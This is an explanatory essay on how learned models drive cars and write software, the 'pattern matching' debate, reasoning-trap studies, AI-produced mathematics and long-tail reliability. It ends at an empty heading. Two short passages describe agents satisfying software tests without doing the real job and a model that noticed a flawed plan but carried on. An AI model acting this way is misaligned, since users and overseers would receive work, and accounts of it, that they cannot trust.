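# Learned statistical models in driving and software: their limits, and whether they lead toward general intelligence

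## Learned models, and why driving and software became the test cases

A learned statistical model is a program that takes its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form, but they do not write out the rules it follows. A training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs come close to recorded examples of the right answer. Driverless cars use such models to recognise their surroundings and choose a path, and the AI systems that write software are also learned models. Both now do work that only people did a few years ago, and researchers disagree about how much further the method can go.

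### Training a neural network

Nearly all of these models are neural networks. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, AI researcher Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares the layers of a neural network to the floors of a tall building. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enters at the bottom. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results up, and the top layer holds the output. The network's parameters determine how each layer transforms its numbers. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, has about 175 billion parameters.

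A network that steers a car can be far smaller. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe one with 250,000 parameters, which they trained at the chipmaker NVIDIA. About 72 hours of human driving supplied the examples. Each example paired a single camera frame with the steering command that the driver was giving at that instant. The team wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight comes out as zero instead of infinity. Suppose the driver is following a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres. The desired output is then 1/50, or 0.020. If the network proposes 0.014, it is off by 0.006. Training aims to make the average squared error over all N examples as small as possible:

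E = (1/N) × Σ (proposed command − desired command)²

The back-propagation algorithm calculates how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower E. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers E, and repeats the process with more frames. Once the error is low enough, the engineers freeze the parameters. The network then turns live video into steering commands, even for bends and weather that no training frame matches exactly.

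Predicting code works the same way with a different measure of error. A language model is a neural network that takes a run of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. For example, this line of Python adds one to every number in a list named `l`: `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Given the text up to `in`, the model divides its probability among `l`, `range` and thousands of other tokens. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to `l`, which is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. Back-propagation then shifts the parameters so that `l` becomes more probable after text like this.

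*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an OpenAI model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The files needed no labels, because the correct prediction is always whatever the programmer typed next. To write a function, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

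This kind of training only reduces prediction error, but the parameters that reduce it can come to encode things nobody labeled. When Bojarski and colleagues fed their network a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road showed up in the activity of its first layers, although no one had marked road edges in the data. A picture of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. Two pictures are only an illustration, but much of the argument between critics and defenders of learned models is about what such internal features amount to.

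### Copying people and learning from a score

The steering network and Codex both learned by copying people, a method called imitation learning. This method can fail when the examples don't show how to recover from errors. Attentive drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting back to it. A network trained only on those recordings makes a small error, ends up slightly off-centre, has no example to copy, and drifts off the road. To prevent this, the NVIDIA team added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive from their office, the car then steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, that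 works out to about twelve takeovers an hour.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without human examples. The model acts, the outcome receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, trains its driving model partly this way. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

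Code can be scored by running it. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each, and counted an answer as correct only if it passed them all. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per problem, at least one answer was correct for 70.2 percent. The model could often produce a correct answer, but not reliably, and the tests could be used to identify the correct ones. The team used the tests only to measure performance, but the results of such tests can also serve as a reward in training. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led self-driving work at Tesla, now holds that this is why models improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked reliably.

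A model can't learn from a score, however, if it never earns a good one. Karpathy described such a failure in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on a system meant to learn by trial and error to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Its random clicking almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers of such systems now start with a language model, which has already learned a great deal from text, and then train it with reinforcement learning. They also use human judgement as a score. Workers pick the best of several answers, as Mitchell describes, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked.

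A language model by itself returns text and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and uses them to decide its next step. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes an unusually simple example in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A script of a few lines starts Anthropic's model Claude with a file of instructions to break the problem into small pieces and work through them. When the session ends, the script starts another. Each new session begins with no record of the last, so Carlini had the model keep progress notes in files for later sessions.

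### Who is responsible for the driving

The phrase "self-driving" covers two very different products. The engineering body SAE International defines the standard scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives a plainer version in *Levels of Automation*. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person at the wheel watches the road throughout and remains fully responsible. In a Level 4 car, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers.

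The levels are based on who is responsible for the driving, not on how well the car drives, so a Level 2 system can go for hours without an error and still be Level 2. According to NHTSA, consumers cannot buy a Level 4 car. They can ride in one through a service such as Waymo's.

Whether driver assistance can grow into full autonomy is in dispute. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route a "false summit" because a supervising human may unconsciously smooth over situations that a car has to handle alone. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driking* reads the remark as aimed at Tesla, which is trying to turn its driver-assistance system into full autonomy. Waymo is not a neutral judge, since the news site Axios points out in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt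 also favour its own head start.

### From modules and code completion to large models

Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986, and in 1989 Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN showed that a trained neural network, tiny by present standards, could steer on public roads. Over the following decades, however, engineers mostly divided driving into smaller tasks. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes the leading systems of its day as collections of separate models, such as one to detect traffic signs, another to mark out lanes and another to track moving vehicles. Google's project, which started in 2009, also used many specialised models. Hand-written code could then decide what to do with the models' results. For example, version 11 of Tesla's software had explicit instructions for roundabouts, as Elon Musk said in a demonstration reported by InsideEVs.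 Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of such code for city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips, according to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. A system that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands, as this one does, is called end-to-end. Waymo also merged its modules into a few large models, but it kept a separate layer that checks each planned path. By August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver.

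Software went through the change faster. Early language models helped programmers finish a line they had begun. Codex could write a whole short function from an English description, and a version of it went into GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant for programmers. Agents then took on much larger jobs. In January 2026 the chief executive of the start-up Cursor announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that the agents had run for a week without human help. A few weeks later Carlini published the result of running sixteen agents for two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. The agents had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it could build the core of the Linux operating system. The programs it produced ran less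 efficiently than those from the standard compiler, GCC, with all optimisations switched off, and it had to use GCC itself for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Still, less than five years earlier, Codex had failed to write most single functions correctly on its first try.

### Why these two tasks

Driving and programming are skilled work that many people do competently without being prodigies, so they offer a better comparison with human ability than chess or exams. They are also open-ended, because nobody can list every possible situation in advance. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, and a car that checks only for free space would drive past, while a sensible driver would turn around. Programming brings less dramatic surprises, such as a client who wants a website that no earlier site quite matches and usually leaves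 much of the request unstated.

New situations arise naturally on the road, but software testers have to create them deliberately. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. Correct answers from a model trained on those solutions would have been little evidence that it could solve new problems.

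The tasks differ most in how much harm a mistake can do and how easily someone can catch it beforehand. Speaking about AI in the physical world, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios, "There is no click reboot." Karpathy says that how serious failures can be is a main reason driving has taken so long. He told Patel that he had a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, but a decade later the service still covered only a small area. In his experience, going from working 90 percent of the time to 99 percent takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9, and each further nine takes the same amount again.

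He does not accept that software is therefore more forgiving of errors, because a flaw in a live system can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, which is worse than most crashes. This is right about software in use, but a program, unlike a lane change, can fail a thousand times before anyone depends on it. When Carlini's agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he set up automatic tests to block changes that broke working code, and the failures wasted only computing time. A car company can rehearse in simulation, but the simulator has to predict how other road users would react, and may get it wrong. Carlini warns, however, that agents will solve whatever problem the software tests set, even if it is the wrong one, and that passing tests seldom means the job is done.

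A model's success at programming might therefore owe much to how easily programs can be checked, and driving shows how learned models perform when checking is harder. This raises three questions. Can these models do open-ended work well enough to be left unsupervised? If they can, does that bring general intelligence closer, meaning roughly the ability to do or learn most of the intellectual work that people can, or does it only show that driving and programming require less of it than people assumed? And what would a machine have to learn, or how would it have to learn it, to be a real advance on the methods described here?

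## What "pattern matching" means and what it rules out

A common answer to all three questions is that these models only match patterns, so they will fail whenever they meet something really new. Federico Nanni, a data scientist at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, makes a version of this argument in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*. He argues that when a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, the result is "still just next-token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". The model does produce one token after another, but that doesn't explain how the network computes which token should come next. "Pattern matching" can refer to at least four ways of doing so.

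### Recall, blending, rules and cues

Suppose a model has learned from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and now receives a new input x.

It might use recall, which means finding a training input identical or nearly identical to x and returning the output stored with it. A car that worked this way could repeat a recorded drive down a street, but it couldn't handle the next street without a recording of that one too. A code model that uses recall reproduces a published solution. Melanie Mitchell describes a likely case in The Yale Review. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

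Blending means averaging the outputs of the most similar examples:

y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, and examples closer to x get larger weights. For the NVIDIA car, a bend of radius r metres needs the steering command 1/r. If the training data has bends of 40 and 60 metres, with commands of 0.025 and 0.017, their average is 0.021. A 50-metre bend needs 0.020, so the average is close enough to keep the car in its lane. But an average can't fall outside the range of the values that went into it. If the tightest bend in the data has a radius of 20 metres, the largest command available is 0.050, so the car runs wide on an 8-metre hairpin, which needs 0.125. Programs can't literally be averaged, but a model can splice pieces of them together. Asked to sort a shop's products by price, it could merge a function that sorts products by name with one that sorts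 orders by price. Splicing fails when the job needs a step that none of the pieces contains.

A general rule is a calculation that gives the right output for every input of a given kind, however far that input is from the training examples. A network that had learned 1/r from its data would steer correctly through the hairpin. In Python, `[i + 1 for i in l]` and `[zq + 1 for zq in l]` do the same thing, and a model that has learned how variables work will treat them alike, even if no file on GitHub has ever used the name `zq`.

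Finally, the model may rely on a misleading cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was partly responding to rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Similarly, a car could learn to brake when the vehicle ahead shows brake lights, then fail to brake for a broken-down van with a dead battery. A code model might treat the output of `get_sorted_users` as sorted because of the function's name, even when the function does no sorting.

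These differences matter most out of distribution, in situations that differ in kind from those in the training data. Recall is useless there, and blending works only between known examples. A rule carries over if it still holds in the new situation. A cue can fail even in a familiar-looking situation when it no longer predicts the right answer. The same network may do all four on different inputs, and it is rarely possible to tell from a correct answer alone which one produced it.

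### The critics' argument

Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. Learned models only match patterns.
2. Pattern matching cannot handle what is new in kind.
3. Therefore learned models cannot handle what is new in kind.

If "pattern matching" means recall or blending, the second premise is true, but the first is a claim about how the networks work internally, and it needs evidence. If the phrase means using any regularity found in earlier examples, the first premise is true of every learned model, since that is what training does. The second premise is then false, because a general rule is also a regularity, and it can hold where there were no examples. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning, and people who make it tend to defend the first with the broad meaning and the second with the narrow one.

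A weaker argument, which doesn't depend on this switch, is that the models have learned some general rules but keep falling back on similar examples and misleading cues, and that users can't tell in advance when this will happen. Mitchell argues something close to this. She writes that current systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". When a person is good at one kind of problem, we can usually infer that they'll be good at similar ones, but we can't reliably infer this about these models.

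Her example is a school arithmetic problem to which researchers at Apple had added an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, which includes the smaller kiwis. A solver that uses every number in a word problem would subtract the 5. All the models in the Apple study did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This weaker argument is about reliability, and experiments can test it.

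### Sentences made of nonsense words

The best recent evidence that language models do more than recall text comes from Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words, endings such as -ed and -ing, and any numbers. Then they asked language models to translate the result into English.

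One passage explains that American federal law overrides state law. In the scrambled version it begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the principle and most of the argument's structure, but it changed the example from a law about hearing-aid labels to one about cigarette warnings. That passage might have been in the training data, so the researchers also used texts that couldn't have been, including an article about an American football trade that they tested on the day it appeared. Gemini correctly turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards, and it recovered the one-year, $12 million contract. But it got both teams wrong and translated "relative mediocrity" as "steady growth", which reverses the writer's point.

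In another text, a forum user asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a post about the flavour enhancer MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef is safe to eat from the packet, and nearly every other detail matched the original.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain these results by arguing that a language consists of patterns at many levels, from single words and idioms to bare sentence frames. Each pattern limits what the unknown words could mean, and together they may leave only a few possibilities. They think people read blurred or misspelled text the same way, and that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not a substitute for it. They add that people don't apply rules reliably either, since adults who can correctly define an even number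 sometimes call 798 odd.

The football article rules out recall, because there was nothing to recall, but it's weaker evidence against blending. Gemini's training data surely included many reports of football contracts, and a mixture of them would look much like this translation, with the wrong teams and a reversed judgement. The subjects (law, sport, groceries) were very familiar, even though the words were new. The paper also consists mostly of worked examples. It plots how similar the translations were to the originals but gives no success rate. And if "pattern matching" covers everything from idioms to abstract sentence frames, as the two researchers want, then saying that a model "only matches patterns" is no longer a criticism and no longer helps predict what the model will get wrong.

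### Known failures and the car wash

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) surveys earlier studies that provide evidence on the other side. Some of the failures it describes look very much like blending. In multiplication, for example, models had more trouble with the last digit of the answer than with the first. The last digit of 347 × 682 is easy for anybody who knows the rule, since it depends only on 7 × 2. The first digit needs a rough sense of the answer's size, which similar problems can supply. The survey also covers the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A, and studies in which models did worse on programming problems after researchers renamed the variables or reworded the description.

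The models named in the survey range from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o3-mini, so these are weaknesses of older systems, and some have since become less pronounced. The survey's first author, Peiyang Song of Caltech, is more cautious than Nanni. He told Live Science that language models are clearly part of the path to general intelligence, but that making them bigger is unlikely to fix every failure.

In February 2026 somebody jokingly asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that even a correct answer proves little. A model might recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because driving is usually the safe answer to such questions. To separate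 the two, they also asked a version of each question without the hidden constraint. For example, somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

They first ran this comparison on seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model favoured walking to the car wash and to a coffee shop. A model that applied the rule "the car must be there" would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance, but none did. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six therefore recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but only because it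 had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

For commercial models, where only the answers are visible, the team wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a minimal edit, such as replacing a couch that somebody has to collect with a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the correct choice. The score, called selectivity, is the share of answers that satisfy the constraint when it applies minus the share that satisfy it when it doesn't, so a model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0.

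| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Respects it when it's gone | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions. Even so, the best models score near the human level, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't reason about unstated conditions at all. All ten models in this part of the study made more errors by applying a constraint that wasn't there than by missing a real one. But they still often missed the constraint in questions like the original, where some object has to be at the destination. On average, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the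 street to have new tyres put on the car.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, contains similar questions, and models averaged 40 percent on them. According to the paper, walking is the sensible choice for most nearby destinations, so the models fall back on the answer that is usually right. They have the knowledge that a car must be present to be washed, but they don't apply it.

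*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation directly. Each of its 1,145 questions is a request for help with a plan that can't work, such as fuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that prompt calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, avoiding 54.8 percent of the traps, up from 44.5 percent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5 percent, up from 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. When the researchers later asked models about the underlying facts, without the plan and the numbers, the models usually answered correctly. Some models pointed out the problem and then carried on with the task, as GLM-5.1 did in 86 percent of the cases in which it had noticed the trap.

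The team deliberately kept questions that had already caused failures, so these percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Both studies also predate the stronger models of autumn 2026. In both, errors came less from missing knowledge than from failing to apply it when a prominent detail suggested a different answer, as we would expect if models rely on misleading cues.

The two studies had different results when they tested remedies. Wu and colleagues found that a short added instruction closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first just made it apply more constraints that weren't there. The result from Li and colleagues is the safer guide, because every question in the Wu study contains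 a trap, so an instruction that made a model treat every question as a trap would appear to work.

The two studies also rank models very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in the paired test, avoided only 14.4 percent of the traps in the other. One test offers two options and the other asks for free-form advice, but such a wide gap between two tests of practical common sense is the unevenness that Mitchell describes.

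### Learning from examples in the prompt

So far "learning" has meant adjusting a network's parameters in training. Language models can also learn a task from a prompt, while their parameters stay fixed. Suppose a prompt reads "3 → 10, 5 → 16, 8 → 25, 20 →". The network uses these examples to calculate which token is likely to come next. A weighted average of the three given answers could be at most 25. A model that answers 61 has applied the rule "multiply by three and add one" to a number outside the range of the examples. Programmers rely on this ability when they paste in a few uses of their company's private code library, which appears in no public file, and ask for another.

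One explanation is that training has given the network a general procedure for finding regularities in any text. A more modest one is that the network learned so many kinds of regularity during training that the examples only have to select one of them. "Multiply and add", for instance, would have appeared in the thousands of textbooks it was trained on.

The text adventure *The Gostak* is a harder test because almost all its vocabulary is invented. It opens with "This is the delcot of tondam, where gitches frike and duscats glake," and the player has to type commands in the same language. According to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, language models without web access can't translate these words at first. They then let a model play unaided. It typed "inspect glauds", and the game responded, "That's not a dape I recognise." After more failures it typed "vorl glauds", and the game prompted it to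 specify which of five glauds it meant. After ten minutes the model could define "dape" as a valid command and "gostak" as the character the player controls.

Many of its other definitions were vague, such as "frike", which it described only as an action that has something to do with gitches. Still, the model had worked out several meanings by acting and reading the results, which neither recall nor a fixed stock of definitions explains. The game keeps English grammar and the conventions of other text adventures, though, and a model could transfer both. Results have been poorer on tasks with less familiar structure. Song and colleagues list inferring a rule from a few examples among the things that even advanced models found difficult. A model also loses what it learns this way when the text is gone, which is why Carlini's agents had to leave notes for their successors.

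### New mathematics

The boldest form of the critics' claim is that a model trained on existing work can't produce anything new. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a new proof can't have been in the training data and a computer can check every step of it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the main figures. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and got results on roughly 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. For 42 percent there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software checks each step. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, which a program could in principle find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more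 results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The best-known result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, dating from 1859, states that all the zeros in question lie on one line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge of the region around that line. OpenAI's model then proved that none has a real part above 7/8. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on 20 November while working with the company's internal Claude models. The essay also notes that only a few years ago people were mocking language models because they couldn't reliably multiply.

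Recall can't explain any of this, and blending and misleading cues can't explain much of it, because Lean rejects a proof with even one false step, however closely it resembles other proofs. Over long stretches the models must be applying rules of inference correctly to statements that no one had proved before, which refutes the claim in its bold form.

A narrower claim is that the models only recombine known methods. The 7/8 proof gives this some support, since the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods work together. Mathematician Roman Sauer reports something similar in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Two of the October solutions use his trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But he calls those solutions "deeply creative", and he found the two problems as far apart as problems can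 be. He also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. A definition of "new" that excludes new uses of old tricks would therefore also exclude much of human mathematics.

Other results fit the narrower claim less well. One settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof does not use one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could build on once they understood them.

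None of this makes a model's advice about the car wash any more dependable. Most practical questions have no pass-or-fail check like the one for proofs, and neither do [the rare situations that a car meets on the road]. People also chose the 4,000 problems, so the number solved can't show whether a model would have picked good ones. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to take charge of deciding which mathematics is worth doing, now that proving things is no longer the hard part.

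## Rare situations and accumulating errors in open-ended tasks

In an open-ended task, nobody can fully list the situations that may come up, or nobody can fully write down what a good result would be. Most work is more open-ended than a mathematical proof, where the mathematician can tell a model exactly what to prove and software can check the answer. Critics argue that rare situations never run out, so a car will always meet something its training didn't cover. They also argue that small errors accumulate, so a long task is almost certain to go wrong somewhere. Both arguments rest on simple mathematics, which is sounder than the conclusions critics draw from it.

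### Unlisted situations and unlisted standards

Driving is open-ended mainly because no engineer can list every situation a car might meet. A sofa may have fallen off a truck, or a police officer may be waving cars through a red light. The goal is less open-ended, since people broadly agree that good driving means reaching the destination, hitting nobody and obeying the law.

With a website, defining success is the harder part. Suppose a florist asks for a site where customers can order bouquets. A developer can test that the pages load and the payments go through. But the florist also expects, without saying so, that the order form will reject Sunday deliveries, because the shop is closed, and that the site won't look like a bank's. A model could pass every test and still deliver a site she won't use. Training on other people's websites would help it guess what florists usually want, but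 it has to ask this florist, or show her a draft, to find out what she wants.

Software also has to handle unforeseen situations, since customers will type things into the order form that nobody expected. The goals of driving can be unclear too, as drivers disagree about how long a considerate driver should wait before merging. But while a car company can find more situations by driving more miles, no amount of extra data will reveal a wish that a client hasn't expressed.

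### The long tail

A fleet of driverless cars that covered 4 million miles a week would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 83 years to cover a million miles, and so might never encounter one. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in a 2025 interview that things a driver might experience once in a lifetime happen to the company's cars every week or every month.

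A large fleet helps with events that happen once in a million miles. Waymo's cars had covered roughly 200 million miles by August 2026, and over that distance such an event happens about 200 times, which is enough to learn from. Events that are much rarer but also much more varied are the harder problem. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 kinds of event, each of which happens once in a billion miles. After 200 million miles, each kind has had only an 18 percent chance of occurring. Together, however, they happen once every 10,000 miles, so the fleet encounters about 400 of them a week, and more than 300 of those are of a kind it has never encountered before.

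Rare situations form the long tail of a graph that ranks kinds of situation from most to least common. The curve drops steeply, then stays close to zero for a very long way. Each kind of situation in the tail has a negligible frequency, but there are so many kinds that together they occur often enough to matter.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Nobody knows how many kinds of rare event there really are. Surprisingly, we can estimate how often new ones will turn up without knowing this. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a log contains n events, and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, then

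chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a car has logged 20 unusual events: seven cyclists running red lights, five pieces of debris, four vans blocking the lane, a loose horse, a flooded underpass, a funeral procession and a pedestrian directing traffic. Four kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20 percent. This works because four of the 20 events would have been new to a log of the other 19, and the next event should be new about as often.

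The estimate is rough with so few events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of events. The typical error could therefore be as high as 17 or 18 percentage points for 20 events, but less than one point for 10,000. The method also assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the log, so a log of summer driving in Phoenix can't be used to estimate how often something new will happen during a Boston winter.

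A deeper problem is that the estimate depends on what the engineers count as a kind. If they record the five pieces of debris as separate kinds (a ladder, a tyre, a mattress, a branch and a bumper), nine kinds appear once and the estimate rises to 45 percent, although nothing on the road has changed.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied the method to machine learning, using recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and a larger share of the data then fell into kinds with few examples. With still finer sorting, about 95 percent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and took the match as a sign that the method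 is general. The match probably reflects how finely the data were sorted, since there are so many diagnosis codes that few of them could appear five times in 275 admissions.

So the method can't measure what share of driving is "really" new, but a company that keeps its categories fixed can use it to see whether new kinds of situation are becoming less frequent as its cars cover more miles.

Nor does a new kind of situation have to cause a failure. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts, where B is the share of situations with too few examples:

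overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on familiar kinds + B × accuracy on unfamiliar kinds

If a fifth of situations are of unfamiliar kinds (B = 0.2) and the model is 99 percent accurate on familiar kinds, its overall accuracy is 89 percent when it is right half the time on unfamiliar kinds, and 98 percent when it is right 95 percent of the time on them. A car that had learned to stop or steer around any large object in its lane could avoid a sofa without having seen one before, whereas a car that relied on recall could not. The critics are right that rare situations never run out, but how much this matters depends on how well the model generalises, and counting situations does not measure that.

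### Why each further nine is costly

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Karpathy's rule of thumb is that every additional nine takes the same amount of work. Speaking to Patel in October 2025, he estimated that Tesla's system had gained two or three nines in the roughly five years he worked on it, from 2017 to 2022, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent would take seven to ten years. This is why he is unimpressed by demonstrations, which may show only that a system has its first nine.

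OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a similar comparison in 2023, also in an interview with Patel. He said his Tesla looked as if it could do everything but clearly had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in the same position. He did not expect the models to disappoint people economically, but he thought that if they did, poor reliability would be the most likely reason. The models he had in mind could not yet complete a software project by themselves, so his remark is a poor guide to what models can do now, but his distinction between being able to do something and doing it every time still holds.

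The long tail of rare situations helps explain why a self-driving car's reliability gets harder to improve. When a car fails on one trip in 100, engineers need about 5,000 trips to collect 50 failures to study. When it fails on one in 1,000, they need about 50,000. Those 50 failures will also have less in common, because the engineers have already fixed the frequent causes.

Showing that the car has improved also gets harder. If it fails at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a failure is about e^(−rm), which falls to 5 percent when rm = 3. To be 95 percent confident that a car fails less than once in a million miles, a company needs 3 million miles without a failure, which our fleet would cover in under a week. For a rate below one in 100 million miles, it needs 300 million miles, or about 75 weeks of driving, and strictly speaking it has to restart the count after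 a major software update.

By this reasoning, each nine needs ten times as much driving as the one before. This can still fit Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work if the fleet keeps growing, if simulation supplies some of the rare events, or if a single fix removes many causes of failure. His rule is also somewhat hopeful, because if equal effort keeps cutting failures by a factor of ten, progress is slow but has no limit. Still, the rule is based on one engineer's recollection, and he wasn't sure whether the number of nines was two or three.

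A count of nines also means little without a unit. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles completes 99 percent of ten-mile trips without a failure (two nines), 99.9 percent of miles (three nines) and, at 30 miles an hour, more than 99.999 percent of seconds (five nines).

Patel said that a coding agent as dependable as a careful driver might make one serious mistake in seven years of work, but it writes code so constantly that it would finish that much work very quickly. He also suggested that software might not need a decade of reliability improvements, because driving teams spent much of theirs building the perception and common sense that today's models already have. Karpathy only partly agreed. He thought the models still had many gaps and that software engineering is a much broader field than driving.

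### How small errors multiply

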